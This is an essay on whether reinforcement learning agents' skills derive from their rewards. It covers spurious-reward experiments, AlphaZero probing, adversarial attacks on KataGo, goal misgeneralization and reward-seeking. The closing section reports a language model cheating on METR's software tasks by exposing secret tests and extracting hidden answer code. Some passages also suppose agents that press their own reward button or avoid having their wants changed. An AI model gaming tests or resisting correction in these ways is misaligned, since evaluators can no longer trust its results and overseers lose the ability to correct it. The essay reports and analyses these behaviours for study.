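Researchers can test the reward's contribution directly in language models by replacing the reward with noise. Engineers first train a *base model* to predict text, mostly written by people. They can then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For instance, the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a program gives it 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, this kind of agent starts with a policy that is already quite capable.

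Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. They then repeated the training with rewards that were uninformative or plainly wrong. Shao and colleagues reported these gains, in percentage points:

| What earned reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreeing with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
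| Correct answers, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Using the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones. The learning method compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so the changes from random rewards should have cancelled out. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to a safeguard called clipping, which limits how far each update can shift the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is 20%, a word with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while a word with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. Common choices therefore have more room to grow than rare ones, and the model's existing patterns become more frequent. One such pattern was writing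 solutions in the style of computer code without running any code. The share of solutions in this style rose from 65% to over 90%, and in these models the style was associated with better answers. The same rewards often produced no gain in two other families of models, Llama3 and OLMo2.

Several researchers doubted that explanation, and some doubted the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in a number of such papers with the scores in official releases and standardised tests, and argued that many apparent gains came from underestimating the untrained model. Others suspected that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for a Llama model, and that the gains largely vanished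 on a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model to retrieving memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the contamination and the clipping explanations, and stresses how strong the model already was before this training. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

Mao and colleagues avoided memorised answers by generating fresh arithmetic problems. They trained saved copies of one model, OLMo-2-7B, from different points in its original training on text. Early on, after 34 billion word fragments, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5. Near the end of this stage, after 3,896 billion, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points from 2.5%, and random rewards by 4.3. Slightly later, once the training text included more specialised material, random rewards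 alone raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. But most of that gain came from half of the eight runs, and at some later points random rewards made the model worse.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave an earlier and a later copy of the model the same sets of written answers with the same random rewards attached. From one set, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy only 2.9. They also prove that a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the difference in gains must come from the models. They allow that the mechanism may be shallow, and that the model may simply become more consistent at producing answers it could already reach.

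These results make it difficult to assign the reward a fixed share of the credit, because its effect depends on what the learner can already do. A correct reward did almost nothing for the early copy. With a correct reward, the copy near the end of the first stage went from nearly always failing to succeeding most of the time. In some later copies, part of the improvement came without a correct reward.

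### What the base model could already do

Even a correct reward may only bring out abilities that a model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@*k*. The model attempts each problem *k* times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

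$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A in 90% and B never. Its average on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model averages about 96%, because it nearly always solves B at least once, while the trained model averages 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues also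 read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 out of 25 problems, so lucky guesses were not the main explanation.

Researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Training a model on the written-out reasoning of a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve, which is evidence against the view that borrowed skill is narrower.

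Researchers at Nvidia replied later in 2025, in the paper *ProRL*, that the training had been too short. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mixture of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, and had suggested that better exploration might. Their finding is best taken as applying to the methods and fairly small models of that time.

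Saying that a solution was "already in" the base model is also problematic because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that typed at random would eventually produce every correct proof. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network likewise gave some probability to every legal move, so it contained the games it later won, but only in the trivial sense that the rules of Go also contained them. Yue and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. But a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, and can't identify which attempt was right, is not competent at the problem, because it lacks the reliability that the reward added.

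People supplied much of the rest, and far more than they did for AlphaGo Zero, by writing the text from which the base model learned its mathematics. On the credit reading, a language model's skill is therefore heavily derivative. But most of those writers had nothing to do with the reward, which was much the same in both cases: a signal at the end of each episode that the answer was right or wrong, or the game won or lost. Training on this kind of reward led AlphaGo Zero to moves that no one had taught it, but in the language models that Yue and colleagues tested, it mostly sharpened what they had learned from human writing. So the fact that someone else specified the reward can't explain why the language models' skill derives more from people than AlphaGo Zero's does.

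## What a trained agent has learned

A trained agent no longer needs its reward to play, and an experiment with AlphaZero shows how much of its skill then lies in the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained it on chess for a million steps and saved a copy of the network every thousand steps. They later had some of these copies play each other without further learning. In sharp, tactical openings, the copy from step 64,000 won 82.3% of its games against the copy from step 32,000 and lost 4.1%. In quieter openings, it won 76.6% and lost 1.2%. Both copies had the same reward function, architecture and search procedure, so the later copy's advantage must have come from what it learned in the extra 32,000 steps.

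The reward function is still partly present in these games, because AlphaZero's search uses the rules to tell a win from a loss. But a network can play well without search. Halina (2021) notes in *Insightful artificial intelligence* that AlphaGo's move-proposing network, playing alone, won 85% of its games against Pachi, an advanced amateur program. It chose each move directly from the position, without working out who would win. This network had learned partly from human games, so its skill did not all come from reward. AlphaGo Zero's network learned without human games, and it also played well without search.

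A trained agent can keep playing well without further rewards, but this doesn't show what it has learned. An enormous table of positions and good replies would also go on winning games without any reward. AlphaZero's network can't simply be such a table, since it plays well in positions that never came up in training. To find out what it has learned instead, researchers have to look inside it.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

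AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, and its reward was not based on bishops or king safety. McGrath and colleagues tested whether human chess concepts had formed in its network anyway. They treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. For example, "has both bishops" is 1 if the player has them and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written formula for evaluating positions, and the researchers wrote another 116.

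Their method was *probing*. They fed the network 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activity of the 16,384 units in one of its layers. They then fitted a linear formula, the probe, that predicts the concept from this activity, and tested it on 30,000 new positions. The fitting procedure penalised formulas that relied on many units. This kept the probe simple, so that it would pick up what the network had worked out and not work out the concept for itself. For concepts that vary by degree, the score is

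$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c$ is the true value of the concept in a position, $\hat{c}$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose the true values in three positions are −2, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so $r^2$ is 0.75.

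McGrath and colleagues also ran two controls. They fitted probes to the raw description of the board, because if a simple formula could compute a concept directly from the board, finding that concept in the network would not show what the network had learned. They fitted other probes to random numbers, to check whether 16,384 units were enough to predict anything at all.

Many concepts were much easier to predict from the network than from the board. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, $r^2$ was very low early in training, rose substantially after step 16,000, and exceeded 0.75 in the middle layers by step 64,000. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network had learned to look at least one move ahead without relying on the search.

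The concepts also appeared in a recognisable order. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the final result from human concepts. The balance of pieces began to help the prediction around training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the piece values that best fitted AlphaZero's estimates were close to the conventional ones. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, gave a similar account before he had seen these results, based on sample games between copies saved during training. He thought the copy from step 16,000 lost because it misjudged the value of material, and the copy from step 32,000 lost to the next one because it misjudged attacks on the king.

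As in the three-state chain, the learning rule computed values that nobody had entered. AlphaZero had to learn that a queen is worth much more than a knight, and the piece values it learned were close to those people had reached over centuries.

AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans, however. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the king's pawn advancing two squares, and players only gradually took up alternatives. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 legal first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down. The variety of human first moves, measured in bits, rose from 0.33 to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero's fell from 4.32 to about 3.

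Separate training runs also produced different preferences. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs that differed only in their random starting point. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of the networks gave about 90% probability to a knight move, the Berlin defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. According to chess theory, the two moves are about equally good. So even a complete description of the reward function and the design would not reveal which defence a particular agent prefers. The difference came from chance, so neither the agent nor its designers deserve credit for it.

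### What a probe can show

A high score means that a simple formula can recover a concept from the network's activity, not that the network uses the concept. The probe may also have found something that correlates with the concept. For instance, a probe for king safety might succeed by detecting how many defenders stand near the king. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two would usually go together there as well.

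McGrath and colleagues explain why the natural remedy, changing one concept and seeing what happens to the play, is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, taking away the queen's protective role also puts the king in check and alters much else in the position. Changing the network's internal activity avoids this problem, but it may push the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its output means little.

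Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the network may store a concept in a form that a linear formula misses. Some concepts were easiest to predict from early layers and much harder from later ones, perhaps because the network uses them in a calculation and then discards them. As with Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the network only makes information already on the board easier to extract.

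McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's evaluation. In all twelve where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to anticipate what comes next. The network had therefore learned an evaluation that suited its own kind of search, rather than simply rediscovering Stockfish's formula.

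Probing is good evidence that training organised the network around features that matter in chess. It can't settle whether the network's states are *about* those features, which is the question in dispute on the content reading. Botanists can likewise infer past rainfall from tree rings, but that doesn't show that the rings are about rainfall.

### Teaching grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched for patterns of activity that distinguished the continuations AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, then filtered the patterns for concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples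 of it and checked whether that version improved on other examples. To test whether it was new, they checked whether patterns found in AlphaZero's games could express it better than patterns found in human games.

They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied others with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

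Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right. It had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from getting used to unusual puzzles. The players may also have learned just to look for stranger moves rather than learning the intended concept.

If the result holds up, it counts against the credit reading. Readers can learn a great deal from Haugeland's encyclopedia, but only because other people knew it first. Nobody at DeepMind knew these concepts, so nobody could have put them into the program. The critic might compare AlphaZero to a telescope, which also shows people things its makers never knew, but unlike a telescope, AlphaZero uses what it has learned to win at chess.

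### Weak opponents that beat strong programs

The strongest evidence against the competence of such programs comes from Go. KataGo is an open-source program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they played Go so badly that amateurs could beat them. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo's stones form a large ring, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until the adversary can capture the whole ring.

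The attack on KataGo also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversaries had never played. Human experts could learn it and then consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, and found that the underlying weakness remained.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports tests of three defences. Go ought to be a favourable case, because the programs already play far better than people on average and making a program harder to exploit need not make it worse at ordinary play. The first defence added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training. The second repeated the cycle of finding an attack and training against it. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, to see whether the architecture caused the weakness. Some of the defended programs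 resisted the original attack, but new adversaries trained against each of them still won most of their games. Many of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

Does a program that loses like this know how to play Go? Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. Strength is how likely something is to behave in a certain way under suitable conditions, and robustness is how wide the range of suitable conditions is. A dog that sits every time its owner tells it to but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a very robust one. KataGo's disposition to win is extremely strong against opponents who try to play good Go, but it collapses against opponents who steer the game towards certain shapes.

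People have similar blind spots. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line that ends in outward-spreading forks looks longer than a line of the same length that ends in arrowheads. The illusion works on most people, even after they learn about it. An experimenter could use it to make someone fail at comparing lines nearly every time. These failures would not show that people can't judge length by eye, because they do it well enough to park a car or cut bread.

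The comparison supports the view that KataGo is competent within limits, but the comparison is imperfect. Someone who knows about the illusion can check the lines with a ruler. KataGo also has a second method, its search, but the attack succeeds even when the search runs at superhuman settings. Misjudging a line rarely matters, whereas KataGo's mistake loses it the game, which is the only thing it is supposed to be good at. The rarity of the weakness also offers little protection, because an opponent who knows about it can exploit it every time.

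The adversaries had the advantage of practising against a fixed opponent, which could not learn from its defeats. Nobody can run the same experiment on a grandmaster, who would notice the trick after a few games and stop falling for it. A human expert can go on learning and KataGo could not, but that difference doesn't show that KataGo's victories over ordinary opponents were flukes.

These defeats don't help the main argument either. KataGo lost because its network misjudged ring-shaped groups. Its reward was correct, since a loss to an adversary still counts as a loss. If the skill belonged to the reward function and not to the agent, it would be difficult to explain how the agent could be so wrong about who is winning when the rule for deciding the winner was correct.

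### Insight in AlphaGo

Halina asked whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. In one of their tests, food hangs from a perch on a long string, and a raven must repeatedly pull up a loop of string and stand on it to reach the food. Some ravens do this on their first attempt. Psychologists define insight as arriving at a complete solution without trial and error, and before calling the ravens' behavior insight, they try to rule out earlier practice and inborn routines. Betty, a crow, became famous for bending a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food, but researchers later found that wild crows of her species also make hooked tools.

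Psychologists often explain insight by two abilities: trying out actions in the mind before performing them, and understanding how things work in general, so that knowledge gained in one setting can be used in another. Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first. Its search explores moves without committing the program to them and favours moves it has rarely examined, so it can find moves it would not have chosen from training alone. The program then plays the move it examined most often. AlphaGo could work out a good reply even in a position it had never met in the millions of games it practised on.

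She denies that AlphaGo has the second ability. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, and a Korean variant adds a bet on the margin of victory. Human players can adjust to such changes, but AlphaGo can't, because everything it has learned concerns the standard game. She concludes that AlphaGo lacks the kind of insight found in animals.

Halina still thinks AlphaGo may be creative in another way. Go players learn proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", which warns against playing too close to the edge. AlphaGo sometimes played repeatedly along the second line and won. Halina suggests that proverbs help people learn but also make them rigid, just as people who see a box as a container for tacks are slow to realize that it could hold up a candle. AlphaGo changed how professionals think about the game, and so achieved what the philosopher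 Margaret Boden calls transformational creativity.

Halina judges AlphaGo by what it can do and how widely it can do it, regardless of who chose the reward. Similarly, experimenters chose the raven's task and hung up the food, but they still regard it as an open question whether the bird has insight.

### Skills that do not fade

Kasirzadeh and McGeer start from Ryle and ask what sort of disposition an artificial agent has. A glass doesn't have to do anything to become or remain fragile, but a pianist has to practise to acquire her skill and keep it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer liken traditional chess programs, which follow rules that programmers wrote, to the glass. Such a program may play well, but it will never develop a reply to a strategy that repeatedly beats it. Reinforcement learning agents have to try things and respond to feedback to acquire their abilities, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer place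 them closer to the pianist.

They call the abilities of these agents "blended" because they differ from human ones. Engineers can copy an agent's whole skill to another machine, but nobody can copy a pianist's. The agent's skill doesn't fade without practice. The agent never gets tired or distracted, but it may fail after a small change in conditions that wouldn't trouble a person, and such failures are hard to predict. KataGo's defeats fit this description. Human skills also adapt more easily. A competent driver needs very little practice to get used to an unfamiliar car or to driving on the other side of the road.

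The contrast with traditional programs is convincing while an agent is still learning, but less so once the learning stops. Like a traditional program, a trained AlphaZero with its updates switched off will never develop a reply to a strategy that keeps beating it. It now differs from the traditional program mainly in its history. A copy lacks even that history, since it has never played a game, but it plays exactly as well as the original.

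Kasirzadeh and McGeer consider a similar case, a perfect physical duplicate of a skilled person, and accept that the duplicate would have the same skills. They argue that in living creatures such skills still depend on practice, because the skills decay without it. This argument doesn't apply to a network whose skill never decays. Practice seems to explain how the ability came about, but not to be part of having it. The history matters on the credit reading, but it isn't a reason to deny that the copy can play.

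## Whether the reward is the agent's goal

The main argument's second premise is that the reward function determines the standard for a reinforcement learning agent's competence. A trained network can go on playing without reward, and its behaviour might then aim at the reward, at something that accompanied reward in training, or at nothing. Many researchers still treat "maximise the reward" as a complete description of the agent's goal, and a serious theory supports their view.

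### The reward hypothesis

According to Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) that, under this definition, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence if the hypothesis were true. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton make a similar conjecture in *Reward is enough* (2021), that maximising reward could give rise to intelligence in general.

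The reward hypothesis is about which goals people can write down as rewards, and *Reward is enough* is about what an agent would learn by maximising a reward. Even if both are true of an ideal maximiser, they don't show that any particular trained agent is one.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since the world is partly random, the preference also has to rank lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. They prove that a reward function with a discount can express a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility.

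| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
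| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step |

The first four axioms guarantee that every history *h* has a utility $u(h)$. One could then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds, but that amount might depend on everything that had happened before, and an agent with a limited memory couldn't compute it. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. If $t \cdot h$ is the history *h* with the step *t* in front, then

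$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

which has the same form as the return: the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the rest.

Wanting to win at Go satisfies all five axioms, but some reasonable goals don't. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and show that a goal with a limit can violate independence. Suppose the taxi's owner wants as many fares as possible, provided that average energy use stays within a budget. Plan A brings 5 fares and exactly meets the budget. Plan B brings 8 fares but exceeds the budget by 2 units, so the owner prefers A. Plan C brings no fares and saves 4 units. If the owner tosses a coin each day between A and C, the average is 2.5 fares. Tossing a coin between B and C gives an average of 4 fares and stays one unit under budget, so the owner now prefers the option with B, and no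 reward function can express both preferences.

Abel and colleagues are more worried about completeness, because it leaves no room for values that people cannot measure on one scale, such as happiness and justice. They recommend being open to other ways of describing goals. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) also opposes reducing every goal to a single number. It replies to *Reward is enough*, in which Silver and his co-authors claimed that a single number could represent weighted mixtures of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

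Bowling and colleagues' analysis partly supports the objection about risk. In one of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot produce this policy, since the right choice depends on an earlier event. Adding the earlier reward to the state description solves the problem.

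These limits only slightly weaken the second premise. The main argument is about agents whose designers wrote a reward function, and a critic can grant that those designers could not have written one for some goals.

### The designer's preferences and the agent's

The theorem doesn't specify who holds the preference. Bowling and colleagues consider two cases. With *subjective goals*, the agent itself holds the preference and can compute the reward from its own observations. With *objective goals*, a designer holds the preference and sends the agent a learning signal. The designer may observe things that the agent doesn't. For example, someone watching a cleaning robot through a ceiling camera might reduce its reward because of dirt behind the sofa that the robot has never seen.

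The five axioms play the same part whether the goal is the agent's own or only the designer's. If the goal in reinforcement learning is nearly always only the designer's, as the critic may say, then the theorem establishes only that the designer's preference can be turned into rewards. It doesn't establish that an agent trained on those rewards will come to share the preference, just as a well-designed bonus scheme doesn't guarantee that sales staff care about the company.

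### Different rewards for the same behaviour

One obstacle to reading a goal off the reward function is that very different reward functions can call for the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to construct them. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for a step from state *s* to state *s′* as follows:

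$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This *potential-based shaping* never changes which policy is best. In the three-state chain from the first section, reaching the end earned 1, every other step earned 0, and γ was 0.9. Suppose the agent can now also step back, and the designer assigns potentials of 0, 1 and 2 to A, B and C, and 0 to the terminal state.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
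|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.8 |
| C to the end | 1 | −1 |
| B back to A | 0 | −1 |
| C back to B | 0 | −1.1 |

The return for walking from A to the end is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, as before. Walking straight to the end is still the best policy, although the agent now receives a penalty for arriving. Someone who read the shaped rewards as a list of the agent's goals would conclude that it was trying to reach C and avoid the end.

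Shaping can speed up learning because it gives feedback before the end, but the added rewards have to take this form. Stepping from A to B earns 0.9, and stepping back earns −1, which the discount turns into −0.9, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. If the designer instead gave 0.9 for each step from A to B or from B to C, with no penalty for stepping back, an agent that moved between A and B forever would earn about 4.7, while one that walked to the end would earn about 2.5. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential. They also proved that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can alter the best policy in some environment.

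Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions in practice often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help bring it about. The reward function alone does not show which parts are which.

Inferring the reward from behaviour, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, is harder still. Researchers often study agents that get a small bonus for varying their actions. For such agents, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, given any policy that sometimes tries every action and any value function, there is a reward function that yields both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for a wider class of problems. In a fixed environment, optimal behaviour reveals the reward only up to shaping terms and changes to the reward in situations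 the agent never reaches.

In the extreme case where the reward is zero everywhere, every action is as good as every other, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so any behaviour is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that no observation can rule this reward out. An agent with zero reward might happen to act as if it had a goal, so a method that always recognised such agents would sometimes mistake other agents for them.

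Bowling and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all possible histories determines the reward uniquely, apart from its scale. But no one can observe such a ranking in an agent. An observer sees what the agent does in some situations and has to guess the rest.

These results undermine the step from "this reward trained the agent" to "this is what the agent is after". Two reward functions may also agree throughout training and disagree elsewhere, and then only a new situation can tell them apart. None of this directly refutes the second premise, because designers know what reward function they wrote, and it does rank policies, even if other reward functions would have picked the same best one. A reward of zero would have been useless for training, since the values in the chain would have stayed at 0.

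### When the coin moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created such a situation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generates new levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

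The CoinRun agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in new conditions acts capably but gets little reward because it appears to pursue something else. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. KataGo's defeats look more like failures of capability, since it misjudged who was winning.

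An agent's score in such tests can be misleading. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. The difference of 3.63 points may just reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent's behaviour fitted the goal "move right", but it also fitted the goal of reaching the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right.

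The agent had two learned parts, its policy and a value function that guided the policy's training. The value function gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was present made no detectable difference to them. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues tried other games too:

- They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward had fitted "yellow" and "line" equally well.
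- In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

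The keys at first had value only as a means to reward, but the agent kept pursuing them when they no longer served that purpose.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. All these agents had the same reward function. The *CoinRun* paper reports that its own learning method produced an agent that went for the coin after further learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had been moved. So what an agent comes to pursue depends on the levels and the learning method as well as the reward.

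Langosco and colleagues partly answer the objection that "the agent pursues the right-hand end" is only a colourful description of a set of reflexes. Given a path through a small grid, they calculate the probability that a goal-seeker produced it rather than an arbitrary policy. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The method needs a list of possible goals, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. The method also tests only whether a goal predicts the behaviour well, and people may mean more than that when they say that something has a goal.

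### Whether trained agents pursue reward itself

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal because its training levels were too uniform. Alex Turner (2022) argues more generally, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that even a well-trained agent shouldn't be expected to have reward as its goal. He distinguishes agents that get a lot of reward from what he calls reward optimizers, which would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to tidy up would rather press its own reward button than put rubbish in the bin.

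Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When someone enjoys eating pizza with friends, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". These thoughts are mostly about pizza and friends, and few are about reward. Similarly, if a person presses a button to reward a robot for binning rubbish, the reward strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise the rubbish and move its arm. The robot might later work out that pressing the button itself would produce reward, but nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to act for that reason. On this view, reward is a tool for shaping an agent and does not describe what the agent values.

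One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. CoinRun fits this pattern well. Another objection relies on theorems that some learning methods are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward. Turner answers that these theorems assume an agent that keeps trying everything, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

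Other AI safety researchers replied to his essay at length. Paul Christiano argued that in a system that understands the world well, the policy "do what I expect to lead to reward" will tend to earn more reward than "complete the task". Training should therefore favour the first policy over time, unless the two always coincide in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an agent trained on people's ratings, which could almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what would please the rater. Christiano also thought that humans were weak evidence on this question, because much more goes on in a brain than a search for reward.

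Steven Byrnes defended a weaker version of the claim, that such agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. In early training, completing the task and getting reward go together, so an agent might come to want either or both. If it comes to want to complete the task, and is clever enough to understand its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

Turner's argument is persuasive for agents like the one in CoinRun, which got through the levels without even seeking the coin that earned the reward. It is weaker for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said he had not yet analysed that case.

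He also limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disputed his conclusion for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero shows why planning matters. Its search scores finished games by the rules, so if it always reached the end of the game, it would look only for wins. In most positions, though, it stops well before the end and relies on what the network has learned.

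Even if Christiano is right, the second premise is still open to doubt. An agent that wanted the reward signal for its own sake would count a faked win as a success because it would still receive the reward, but its designers would not.

### Success by the assessor's standard

Someone who evaluates an agent may apply a standard that differs from both the reward and whatever the agent pursues. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same test software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one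 case, the model submitted intermediate work containing hidden code that exposed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
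| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

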